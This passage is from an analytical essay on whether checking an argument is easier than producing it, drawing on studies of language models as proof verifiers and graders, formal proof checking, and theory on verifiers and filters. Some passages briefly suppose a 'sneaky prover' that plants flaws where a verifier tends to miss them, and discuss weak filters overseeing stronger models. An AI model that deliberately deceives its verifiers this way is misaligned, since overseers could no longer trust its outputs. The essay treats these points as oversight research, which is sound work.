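Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The weaker language models accepted more of both the good and the bad steps, and the weakest accepted almost all of them. The models' ranking as verifiers roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum solving ability before it can verify at all. That fits Socrates' view of doctors, and is compatible with a verifier being somewhat weaker than the prover.

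A larger test came out the following year. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 proofs that language models had written for university mathematics problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof of a stated result. This makes the test unusually informative about premise 3, because the verifier is told the conclusion, which is the same in flawed and valid proofs, and so can't use it to tell them apart. A verifier that does better than chance on these problems must be responding to something in the proofs.

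All the models did better than chance, but not by much. In the table, r is the share of valid proofs that each model accepted, and w is the share of flawed proofs it accepted. The last column applies the odds formula to a proof that had a 25% chance of being valid.

| Model | Score for proving doctoral-level problems | r | w | r/w | Chance that an accepted proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
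| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 48.9 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 3.0 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 34% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were equally good at proving doctoral-level results, but Claude accepted flawed proofs more than twice as often. As a verifier, Claude performed about the same as gpt-oss-120b, which could prove almost none of these results. Some of this may be due to how strict each model is by default, since a more lenient verifier accepts more valid and flawed proofs alike.

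These rates are probably worse than the models would achieve on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept mainly those on which its verdicts varied. On the other hand, the model-written proofs were attempts at correct ones. A sneaky prover, trained to write flawed proofs that pass, would presumably push w higher.

Rejecting a flawed proof is also not quite the same as finding its flaw. Kong and colleagues scored the verifiers a second time, giving credit only where the explanation matched the experts' account of what was wrong. GPT-5.5's score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1. Some of its correct rejections must therefore have rested on a mistaken or incomplete reason. By this stricter standard the best overall score was 65.1 out of 100, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid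 and flawed proofs, so a verifier can't do well by accepting nearly everything.)

Kong and colleagues compared proving and verifying directly on 31 doctoral-level problems. Across eleven models, the better provers were better at rejecting flawed proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), so proving ability was a poor guide to overall verification (0.21). GLM-5.2 was the best overall verifier on these problems but scored 36 for proving them, compared with 62 for GPT-5.5 at its highest effort. In the full test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

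Eleven models are too few to say much about the weaker correlations. The strong one matters because soundness depends on rejecting flawed arguments, and models that are better at solving do seem to be better at this. But a model can still miss the kinds of error it rarely makes. GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs, yet 74 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted contained such errors.

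In the clearest case of a verifier outdoing a stronger solver, Kong and colleagues trained a small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on about 2,000 expert assessments of proofs and a further 1,200 repaired ones. Before this training, the model scored 16.7 for proving doctoral-level results. The verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. On 94 proofs held out of training, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and 15% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and 20%. The ratio r/w is 5.3 for the small model and 3.2 for GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 is better at proving things.

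This looks like strong evidence against the claim that verifying takes as much ability as solving, but the verifier may have seen the problems before. Although the 94 proofs were new to it, its training included expert assessments of other proofs for problems in the same collection, so it may have learned a good deal about how to prove these particular results. A test on entirely new problems would show how much of its advantage comes from knowing how to find flaws.

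### What a reference answer adds

A judge that has been given the correct answer can still mark a solution badly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as judges on 224 exam solutions written by high-school students. The models solve problems of this level almost perfectly, and each also had a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the points for every step. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, still differed from the human expert's mark by two points or more on 26% of the solutions, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.2, did so on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the solutions, the two human marks never differed by that much.

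The students' way of writing seems to be part of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more on 29% of the students' solutions, compared with 13% of the solutions language models wrote for the same problems.

These figures include disagreements over grading, so they don't mean that the judges accepted a quarter of the wrong answers. Mao and colleagues looked at the 64 student solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged most. In 26, the disagreement was over how heavily to penalize a mistake, and in 18 it was over skipped steps or unusual presentation. The remaining 20 concerned gaps in the logic, which Gemini tended to let through. Only this last group bears on soundness. A judge who knows the right answer can see whether the student reached it, but still has to read the student's reasoning to find out whether it is valid.

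Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured the effect of a reference solution directly, and also tested what a false one does. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. An older model, GPT-3.5, had written the answers. The false solutions were official ones with a mechanical change, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. Taking the average of the five models' marks, the typical error was

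- 12.7% of the available marks with no solution,
- 8.3% with the official solution,
- 31.6% with the false solution.

For comparison, individual human markers differed from the majority verdict by 5.1% on average.

Giving the models the right answer removes about a third of their error, while giving them a wrong one more than doubles it. Much of the added error came from marking down correct answers. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the models' errors were roughly 4% to 12% without a solution and 29% to 60% with a false one. The models were rejecting answers whose conclusions differed from the one in the deliberately altered solution.

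The instructions probably contributed to this. In the tests with a solution, Yeadon and colleagues told the models to mark by comparison with it and to be strict. A model that followed these instructions exactly would have marked many correct answers as wrong. The models also didn't rely on the solution alone, since they still ranked the answers roughly in order of quality. The rank correlation with the human marks was 0.85 with no solution and 0.77 with a false one.

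A true but incomplete reference can also mislead a judge. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied open-ended factual questions that come with a list of accepted answers. They found 26 answers that were factually correct but missing from the lists. Judges that saw only the list gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had facts from a search gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

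Feng and colleagues then designed a grader that accepts any answer matching the list and otherwise consults a short note of facts. A language model compiles the note from the question alone, before the grader sees the answer, so a misleading answer can't influence its contents. In effect, the grader looks up the answer independently and compares, which works well. But because much of its reliability comes from that research, it is closer to the verifier in the four-premise argument than to one that saves effort by checking.

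Feng and colleagues tested their new grader on 384 new answers with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from 2026. It gave right answers an average score of 0.92 and wrong ones 0.07. A simple yes-or-no judge with only the list gave right answers 0.80 and wrong ones 0.03. Feng and colleagues prefer their grader because its average error is lower. But if these scores are treated as acceptance rates, r/w is about 13 for the new grader and about 30 for the simple judge. Acceptance by the simple judge is then stronger evidence that an answer is right, although that judge also rejects about a fifth of the right answers. A developer who is training a model with a judge and worries most about false acceptances might reasonably choose the simple one.

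All of these measurements depend on someone knowing which answers are right. Yeadon and colleagues found this condition hard to meet when they studied short essays on topics such as the debate between Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn about how science progresses. Five experienced markers graded the same 60 sets of essays, and the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05, so they hardly agreed on which were better.

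Giving the models a marking guide barely changed their marks. Giving them five example sets with the human marks attached raised their average from 52 to 64, close to the human average of 66. The models had learned what mark an essay usually gets, but their ranking of the essays was still almost unrelated to the human ranking.

Calculating r or w for essays like these requires prior agreement on which of them are good. The same is true of much informal argument about policy or philosophy, where premise 2 is most plausible. The measured values of r and w come almost entirely from mathematics, physics and simple facts, where flaws are easiest to find.

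## Whether a perfect verifier already contains the solution

Every verifier in these experiments accepted some wrong answers or flawed proofs. According to Premise 4, a verifier that never accepts a wrong argument could have answered the question by itself. Testing this claim doesn't require building such a verifier, only working out what a person could do with one.

### Solving by trying every argument

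Suppose someone has a fully robust verifier but no prover. They can generate every possible argument, shortest first, and run the verifier on each one until it accepts. Completeness guarantees that the search ends, because the verifier accepts at least one argument for every question. Soundness guarantees that the accepted answer is right. There are 2^L arguments of L bits, and roughly twice that many of L bits or fewer.

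The owner needs only time for this search, not knowledge of the subject. In that sense the verifier determines the answer, and premise 4 is true in principle. But a 40-character sentence takes up 320 bits at eight bits per character, so there are 2^320, or about 2 × 10^96, possible strings of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The search therefore doesn't support the strong version of the conclusion, that the verifier can find the answer with about as much computation as it needs to check one argument.

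How long the search takes depends on what the verifier needs as input. The two letters about the swollen leg argue for two possible diagnoses, a blood clot and a skin infection. If a verifier could correctly judge either diagnosis without a supporting argument, its owner could make the diagnosis in two checks, and premise 4 would be true in practice. If the verifier accepts only a well-supported letter, the owner first has to find such a letter among all possible texts.

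Premise 4 connects to premise 2 if the arguments in some domain contain nothing the verifier can use, so its verdict depends only on the question and the conclusion. Its owner can then leave out the arguments and submit each possible conclusion in turn. When there are only a few possible conclusions, the verifier is a solver. This shortcut fails if the verdict depends on something in the argument, such as a suggestion to arrange an ultrasound scan.

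*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how solving relates to verifying when only the final answer is checked. If a question has exactly one right answer, a solver can verify a proposed answer by solving the question and comparing the two. Using a verifier to find the answer, however, can take exponentially many checks. When a question has many right answers, solving gets easier because a guess is more likely to be right, but comparing with a single known answer no longer works.

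They also tested Qwen models of several sizes on two sets of exam questions, and the models' scores for verifying and solving were close. This is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it looks, because a model got verification credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. Questions in one set have up to ten options. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 60% of the time, which is about what the largest models scored for solving. The models also saw answers without arguments, so they could reject an answer only by judging its conclusion.

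### A factoring example

One multiplication confirms that 8051 = 83 × 97. Someone given only 8051 can divide it by each prime in turn and will find the factor 83 on the 23rd try. For numbers with twice as many digits, multiplying the factors by the school method takes about four times as long, but the number of primes to try is roughly squared.

There is a quicker way to factor 8051, though. The number is 49 less than 8100, so it equals 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Someone who notices this does hardly more work than someone who checks the answer. The gap between solving and checking therefore depends on the best available solving method, and a better method can close it without any change to the verifier.

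### A prover that is usually wrong

Anyone with a better source of guesses would use it instead of trying texts in order of length. Suppose each attempt by a language model at a certain question has a 2% chance of producing an argument that the verifier accepts. With a perfect verifier, it then takes 1/0.02 = 50 attempts on average to succeed, and 149 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Chandak and colleagues give the general rule that random guessing takes S/A checks on average if A out of S possible texts are right.

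Premise 4 is much closer to true here, since a verifier and a poor model together make an excellent solver. However, the model does most of the search by narrowing an astronomical number of texts to about fifty. Without the model, the verifier's owner is back to blind search.

The figure of 50 also assumes that the model has a 2% chance of solving this particular question. A model that always solves 2% of questions and never solves the others has the same average score, but repeated attempts would not help it. The verifier has to be perfect too, because each further attempt gives an imperfect one another chance to accept a wrong argument.

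### Why both "yes" and "no" need arguments

Fortnow asks whether any 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another. A list of their names would prove that the answer is "yes", but nobody knows a short argument that would always prove a "no". If no such group exists, a verifier for "yes" rejects every list, and someone searching with it can conclude "no" only after trying them all. If arguments can be of any length, as with the question of whether a program ever stops, there are infinitely many to try, so the search can never establish a "no".

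If both answers have checkable arguments, the owner can search for both at once, and one search has to succeed. Such questions may still be hard to solve, and factoring is a likely example. The full factorisation of 8051, 83 × 97, proves that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 85. It also proves that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 80, because 83 and 97 are both prime, which a computer can check quickly.

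The same kind of argument works for numbers of any size. A verifier that checks factorisations is therefore complete, and sound against every prover, on both kinds of answer. Nobody has published a quick way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so as far as anyone knows, this verifier can't solve the problems it checks. Premise 4 therefore doesn't follow from full robustness alone, and if it is true of informal arguments, it must be because of something about those arguments.

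### Checkers that can't be solvers in disguise

A sceptic might still suspect that a checker works by solving the problem itself. Computer scientists had to deal with this suspicion when they designed algorithms to check untrusted software. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed the idea of a program checker, which judges a program's answer on one input and may ask the program for its answers on others. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate the definition:

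- if the program is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k;
- if the program is wrong on the input in question, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

The user chooses k, and k = 20 makes the chance of a mistake less than one in a million. If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the definition allows either verdict.

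Every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. Premise 4 is true of that checker. To exclude it, Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent running the untrusted program. A checker that meets this requirement can't contain a solver, because running the solver would take too long.

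For most problems, nobody knows how fast the best possible solver is, so the practical test is to compare the checker with the best known solver. A checker that passes this weaker test could still be able to solve the problem, but it would have to do so faster than any known solver.

Their main example is a calculation used in the RSA cipher, which raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after a division. Suppose a program outputs 9 as the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 13, but the correct remainder is 10. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and has the program compute the remainders of 2^3 and 2^13, which it correctly gives as 8 and 2. Since 2^10 × 2^3 = 2^13, multiplying the remainders for 2^10 and 2^3 should give a number that also leaves a remainder of 2. But 9 × 8 = 72 leaves 7, so the checker has found an error without working out 2^10.

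A program's wrong answers could also be consistent with each other. The full checker therefore works out the smallest cases itself, then uses them to test exponents with twice as many digits, and so on. Doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the multiplications the fastest known method needs, but adds only a fixed number to the check.

This method relies on an exact law that connects a question's answer with the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Informal domains rarely have such laws. Someone can test an economist's forecasts for consistency, since a recession next year can't be more likely than a recession within the next two years, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Program checkers also assume that the program's answer to one question doesn't depend on what the checker asked before. A prover that remembers earlier questions could adjust its later answers, so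 a program checker isn't necessarily sound against every possible prover.

### Checking a rule that someone else has learned

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) allows the prover to adapt and gives it unlimited computing power. Suppose a client pays a company to train a spam filter. The client could use cryptography to confirm that the company ran the promised training procedure, but the filter might still be bad because the training data were poor. The client wants to know how good the filter is without collecting enough data to train one themselves.

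Goldwasser and colleagues call this PAC verification, after a standard theory of learning in which a learner only has to be "probably approximately correct". *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the goal as a protocol in which the verifier needs fewer labelled examples with the prover's help than it would need to learn alone.

The check is easy if some rule in the family under consideration makes no errors. The client tries the company's rule on fresh examples and counts its mistakes. For an error tolerance of ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, however complicated the rules are. Learning takes on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the largest number of items that the family's rules can label in every possible way. With ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000, and ignoring constant factors, the client needs 100 examples and a learner needs 10 million. Since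 d can be arbitrarily large, the gap has no upper limit, and unlike the gap for factoring, it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

If no rule in the family is perfect, a rule that is wrong 15% of the time could be the best available or a very poor one, so the company also has to show that no other rule does much better. Goldwasser and colleagues show how it can do this for rules that predict "yes" for every score above some cutoff.

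Suppose the company points out that 10% of all cases score below 40 but are really "yes", while another 10% score above 60 but are really "no". Any cutoff low enough to get even one case in the first group right gets the whole second group wrong, so every cutoff is wrong on at least 10% of cases. The client can estimate the size of both groups from a modest random sample.

For rules made up of d such cutoffs side by side, the client needs about √d examples to check the company's rule, and about d to learn one (ignoring logarithmic factors). If d is a million, checking takes roughly a thousand examples and learning takes roughly a million. Any rule the client accepts is guaranteed to have at most about twice the error of the best one.

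Goldwasser and colleagues also found a family of rules for which checking saves almost no data. Every rule in it labels exactly half of the items "no". In the cases they use for the proof, the right label is always "yes", so the best rule is the one whose "no" items come up least often. To confirm that the company has found it, the client has to learn how often the items come up, which takes as many examples as learning the rule, up to a logarithmic factor. So if the resource is data, premise 4 is provably true of some families of rules and provably false of others. However, an accepted rule in this family has to be almost as good as the best one, while an accepted cutoff may have about twice the best cutoff's error. This looser standard doesn't explain why checking the cutoffs takes so few examples, since learning them to that standard also takes about d examples.

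The method from the easy case also works for some informal questions, because the client never has to understand why the rule works. Someone can judge a forecaster or a doctor by sampling past cases and counting how many turned out as predicted. This requires many similar cases with known outcomes, so it can't settle a single diagnosis or the effect of a policy that no country has tried.

### Rejecting bad inputs and answering correctly

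Other results favour the argument. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a program misidentifies it. Researchers who struggled to build programs that still identify such inputs correctly often turned to detectors, which may refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious and seemed easier to build. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, leaving aside the computation needed, detection is hardly easier than correct identification.

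Suppose a detector identifies an original photograph correctly, and either identifies or rejects every altered version within distance ε of it. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers, and that is right about every version within distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within distance ε/2 for one that it doesn't reject, and use its answer for that image.

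The search must succeed, because the original is within distance ε/2 of the altered version and the detector accepts the original. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never gives a wrong answer, so its answer must be right.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr cites evidence that such classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, so a slow but highly robust classifier would be a breakthrough. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector reportedly had 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested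 only against a fixed set of attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them with stronger ones.

This theorem is weaker support for premise 4 than it may seem, because the detector can already identify unaltered photographs. Tramèr shows that a solver that may refuse to answer under attack can be turned into one that doesn't need to refuse, but not that a verifier that can only accept or reject can be turned into a solver.

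The proof also needs a measure of distance in which the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to any third point. Tramèr notes that the proof doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property. Informal arguments have no obvious measure that would work. Adding the word "not" can reverse an argument's conclusion, and two arguments with the same meaning may share very few words.

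Tramèr's way of testing suspicious claims carries over better. Suppose someone claims to have a fully robust verifier for questions of economic policy, and a language model has a 2% chance of producing an acceptable argument on each attempt at a question. The claim implies that anyone with the model and the verifier could settle each question in about fifty attempts on average. Someone who finds that incredible has good reason to doubt the verifier. Such a verifier would be nearly as surprising as a system that could answer the questions by itself, even though the verifier might not be able to do so.

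### Telling a pattern from noise

Tramèr's construction and the search through all arguments are both too slow to use. *On Learning vs. Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017) and *Agnostic Learning by Refuting* (Kothari and Livni, 2017) independently prove a link between judging and solving that holds for efficient programs. The judge receives labelled examples and has to decide whether the labels follow some rule in a known family or come from coin flips, a task called refutation. Anyone with an efficient judge can build an efficient program that learns the rule, and the reverse also holds.

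Building a judge from a learner is easy. The learner finds a rule using some of the examples, and the judge tests the rule on the rest. If the labels are coin flips, the rule will be right only about half the time.

For the other direction, suppose the judge reports that the labels are random at most 1/3 of the time when they follow a rule, and at least 2/3 of the time when they are coin flips. If we start with 100 examples whose labels follow a rule and replace the labels with coin flips one at a time, the chance that the judge reports random labels must rise by at least 1/3 in total, or at least 1/300 per replacement on average.

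A learner can use this to predict an unknown label. It picks a random position in the list, keeps the true labels before it and fills in the later ones with coin flips. It then guesses the unknown label, puts the guess in that position and runs the judge. If the judge reports a rule, the learner keeps its guess. Otherwise, it switches to the other label. Vadhan shows that this prediction is right with probability at least (1 + 1/300)/2, or about 50.17%. Boosting, a standard method, then combines many weak predictors like this into an accurate one.

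Vadhan's version covers labels that fit a rule perfectly, while Kothari and Livni's also covers labels that fit one only partly. A learner can count as efficient and still be much slower than the judge it is built from. In Kothari and Livni's construction, a judge that needs m examples yields a learner that takes about m²/ε² times as long as the judge, or a million times as long when m = 100 and ε = 0.1.

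Even so, this is much closer to premise 4 than a search through 2^L arguments is. But the judge receives only the data, and no prover suggests a rule. If a prover does suggest one that fits perfectly, the client in Goldwasser and colleagues' easy case can check it on a few fresh examples, however hard it was to find. For example, nobody knows a quick way to learn rules such as "A and B, or C and not D" in general, so by Vadhan's theorem nobody knows a quick way to refute them either, but the client can still check a proposed rule easily.

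A prover who believes that the labels are coin flips has no obvious short argument to offer, so the judge has to reach that verdict alone. Someone trying to prove that Facebook has no group of 300 mutual friends faces much the same problem. Similarly, a doctor with a pile of case reports and no explanation may find it as hard to tell whether they contain a pattern as to find one. The task is easier if a colleague suggests a particular pattern.

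### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no much weaker filter can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones. The paper adds that a filter as capable as the untrusted model would make that model redundant, since people could use the filter's abilities directly. People would also have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

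The remark about redundancy resembles premise 4, but being equally capable doesn't mean doing equal work. One mathematician may spend a year finding a proof that an equally good mathematician checks in a week. The second could perhaps have found the proof too, but would also have needed a year. A capable filter makes the model redundant only if checking the model's work takes about as much work as doing it.

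Ball and colleagues' theorem applies to requests in ordinary language, so informality does not rule out using it. However, their filter has to let through nearly all innocent requests, whatever their form, whereas a complete verifier can require arguments to be in a form it can check. The theorem therefore counts against judging whatever a stronger model produces, but not against requiring the model to explain itself in a checkable way.

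### The perfect classifier in the equilibrium proofs

In an idealised version of Kirchner and colleagues' training game, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers may follow any strategy. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier is complete and sound exactly when this game is at equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that at least one verifier makes no errors on the provers' solutions.

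Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar theorem for a game in which one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. They specify that their error-free verifier is a perfect classifier, which judges every possible solution correctly.

The mathematics here seems to assume premise 4. Both papers count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a perfect classifier is in effect an answer key. If the answers to a set of school problems are whole numbers below 1,000, anyone with a perfect classifier could solve each problem in at most 1,000 checks by submitting possible answers without any reasoning.

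But Kim and Lee use the perfect classifier only to show that an error-free score is possible, and they point out that the verifier at equilibrium doesn't have to be one. It must reject every wrong solution and accept the correct ones that the honest prover gives, but it may reject correct solutions in other forms. For the problem about the three exams, it could reject any solution that doesn't show every line of arithmetic, including the bare answer "45 minutes", so its owner couldn't find the answer by submitting bare answers.

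In these proofs the verifier can be any mathematical function, so a perfect classifier is always available. Kirchner and colleagues assume that their real verifier, a small language model, couldn't solve the problems alone even with unlimited data. It can then reach the error-free score that the proof requires only if it has a way to judge solutions without mistakes other than solving the problems itself. For informal arguments, someone would have to find a form of argument that lets a verifier catch every error that matters even when it knows too little to find the answer.

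## Checking an argument one step at a time

An argument written out in small steps is the most obvious candidate. An argument that claims to prove something false must contain a false premise or a faulty step, so a verifier that can judge every premise and step can tell it from a correct one, even without knowing what conclusion the steps lead to. Premise 2 is therefore false for that verifier.

### Why this works for formal proofs

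In a formal proof, every step applies a rule from a fixed list, and each rule depends only on the form of the lines it uses. One rule lets the prover write "Q" after "P" and "if P, then Q". A program can check such a step by comparing symbols, without knowing what P and Q mean or which theorem the proof is about. The time it takes to check the whole proof depends mostly on the proof's length, not on how hard it was to find.

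A correct proof checker is therefore sound against every prover, and complete for every question that the formal system can settle. But it can't serve as a practical solver, because there is no computable limit on how long a search for a proof may take. If a program could compute a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement, it could try every proof up to that length and so decide whether a given statement has a proof. No program can do that for every statement about whole numbers. Premises 2 and 4 therefore both fail here. The guarantee depends on the checker being correct, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug.

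Completeness also depends on the prover writing a lot. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, in three papers totaling fewer than 70 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian needed a book of more than 500 pages to fill in the details. According to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mathematicians and AI agents then turned the argument into a complete Lean proof, doing most of the work within half a month. The prover does this extra writing, so it doesn't reduce the verifier's advantage. However, a prover who is right but can't write out the steps can't convince the verifier.

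The steps also have to be small. One proof in *LeanPRM* puts a whole induction argument, which builds up from smaller cases to larger ones, into a single sentence without enough justification. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only to the step after the faulty one. To judge such a sentence, a verifier has to work out the missing argument, which means solving that part of the problem itself. At the extreme, an argument that goes from the question to the answer in one step saves the verifier no work.

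### What goes wrong in ordinary language

Suppose someone argues that Ana's passport is valid until May and her trip ends in April, so border officials will let her in. The step looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that some countries require six months' validity. The argument relies on a false, unstated premise. A verifier could insist that provers state every premise, but honest writers leave out many things their readers take for granted, so strictly enforcing the rule would reject most correct arguments too.

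A word can also change its meaning between steps. For example, someone might argue that a regulator has found a drug safe, that people can take safe things without seeing a doctor, and that people can therefore take this drug without seeing one. The regulator meant that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for patients under treatment, but the second premise is true only if "safe" means harmless in everyday use. Both premises are true, but in different senses of "safe", and a verifier that reads the sentences separately is especially likely to miss the change.

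Misquoted theorems are hard to spot for a different reason. A prover might claim that, by a well-known theorem, a smooth curve has a peak or a valley wherever it is flat, and conclude that y = x³ has one at x = 0, where it is flat. The real theorem is the converse, that smooth curves are flat at their peaks and valleys, and y = x³ has neither because it keeps rising. The prover has applied the quoted theorem correctly, so the verifier can catch the mistake only by knowing the real theorem or looking it up.

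Sometimes the error comes before any reasoning. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20%, to £60, and a prover is asked for the original price. A prover who writes x = 60 − 0.2 × 60 correctly calculates £48, but the right equation is 1.2x = 60, which gives £50. Checking the calculation line by line doesn't help, because the mistake is in turning the question into an equation.

An argument can also leave out a case. Take the claim that x² is at least x for every number x. If x is 1 or more, multiplying both sides of x ≥ 1 by x gives x² ≥ x. If x is zero or negative, x² is at least zero and x is at most zero, so x² ≥ x. Both parts are correct, but the claim is false for x = ½, whose square is ¼. To notice the gap, the verifier has to check whether the two cases cover every number. A formal checker would require a proof that they do.

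Language models also overlook missing parts of an argument. One proof in *LeanPRM* is supposed to find two numbers with a certain property, but it introduces a new symbol at step 19 and then stops. Four leading commercial models accepted all nineteen steps, while a small model trained on the *LeanPRM* data rejected step 19.

To catch these problems, a verifier can also check whether the cases cover everything, whether each important word keeps its meaning, and whether the last line answers the question. None of these checks requires knowing the answer, so the examples don't establish premise 2. But nobody can show that a list of such checks is complete for arguments in ordinary language, whereas a logician can show this for the rules of a formal system.

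People also make many informal arguments without claiming that every step is certain. If each of fourteen steps has a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all fourteen are right is 49%. A verifier that accepts any step this likely to be right would accept the whole argument, although the argument is more likely than not to contain an error.

Such an argument can reach a false conclusion without containing a bad step. Suppose 95 of every 100 patients with a certain set of symptoms have a skin infection. A letter concluding that one of these patients probably has an infection is well reasoned, even if the patient is among the other five and has a blood clot. A verifier can't reject this letter by finding a flaw in it. The verifier could accept only arguments that settle the question, but then it would be incomplete wherever the available evidence doesn't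 settle it. This seriously limits the step-checking reply, since much of medicine and nearly all of economic policy depend on inconclusive evidence.

### The arithmetic of a hundred steps

Even where every step is either valid or invalid, small error rates add up. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, and the verifier wrongly rejects each valid step with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that the whole argument passes is

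0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the verifier rejects 63% of correct arguments. Suppose it also catches 90% of flawed steps. A wrong argument with a single flaw passes if the verifier misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other 99 steps:

0.1 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

The ratio r/w is 0.99/0.1, or 9.9, regardless of the number of steps. If a quarter of the arguments are correct and each wrong one has a single flaw, about 77% of those that pass are correct, whether they have ten steps or a thousand. But completeness, the share of correct arguments that pass, falls as arguments get longer. To pass 90% of correct 100-step arguments, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about one step in a thousand.

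Checking each rejected step a second time recovers most of the correct arguments that were rejected. If the verifier rejects only steps that fail both checks, and the checks are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01% per step and 99% of correct arguments pass. But the verifier then catches only 81% of flawed steps, so about 19% of wrong arguments also pass, and r/w drops to 5.3.

These figures depend on the verifier's mistakes being random. In practice, a verifier that misjudges a certain kind of step will probably misjudge it again on a second look. A prover that knows this can put the flaw in such a step, and its wrong argument will then pass about as often as a correct one, however high the average catch rate.

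### Strict checking of research proofs

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested how far careful step-checking can go without a formal language. An AI agent splits a proof into steps and writes out each one in more detail, listing separately what comes from the rest of the proof, what comes from outside theorems and what is routine. The agent must give the exact statement of every outside theorem it uses, with a proof or a precise source. It may call a step flawed only if it can point to a false statement or an invalid inference, and it must recheck that objection before rejecting the proof. It accepts the proof only after verifying every step.

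The test used 21 proofs that language models had written for research problems. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. To score on an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt to GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| One prompt to Codex 5.4, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
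| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent, using Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 |

The proof that fooled all three simpler methods relied on a false result presented as known. It applied a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, to infinite shapes for which the rule doesn't hold. The agent caught the error because it had to find support for the rule.

The agent's three mistakes on valid proofs came from unstated premises. In one case, specialists assume by convention that the groups are linear (roughly, that matrices can represent them), but the general definition doesn't guarantee this, and the agent did not assume it. In the other two, specialists take certain numbers to be positive, but the official definition allowed them to be zero, which would have made a later step impossible. In all three cases, the agent lacked knowledge of the field rather than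 knowledge of the answer, much like the examiner in Plato's *Charmides*.

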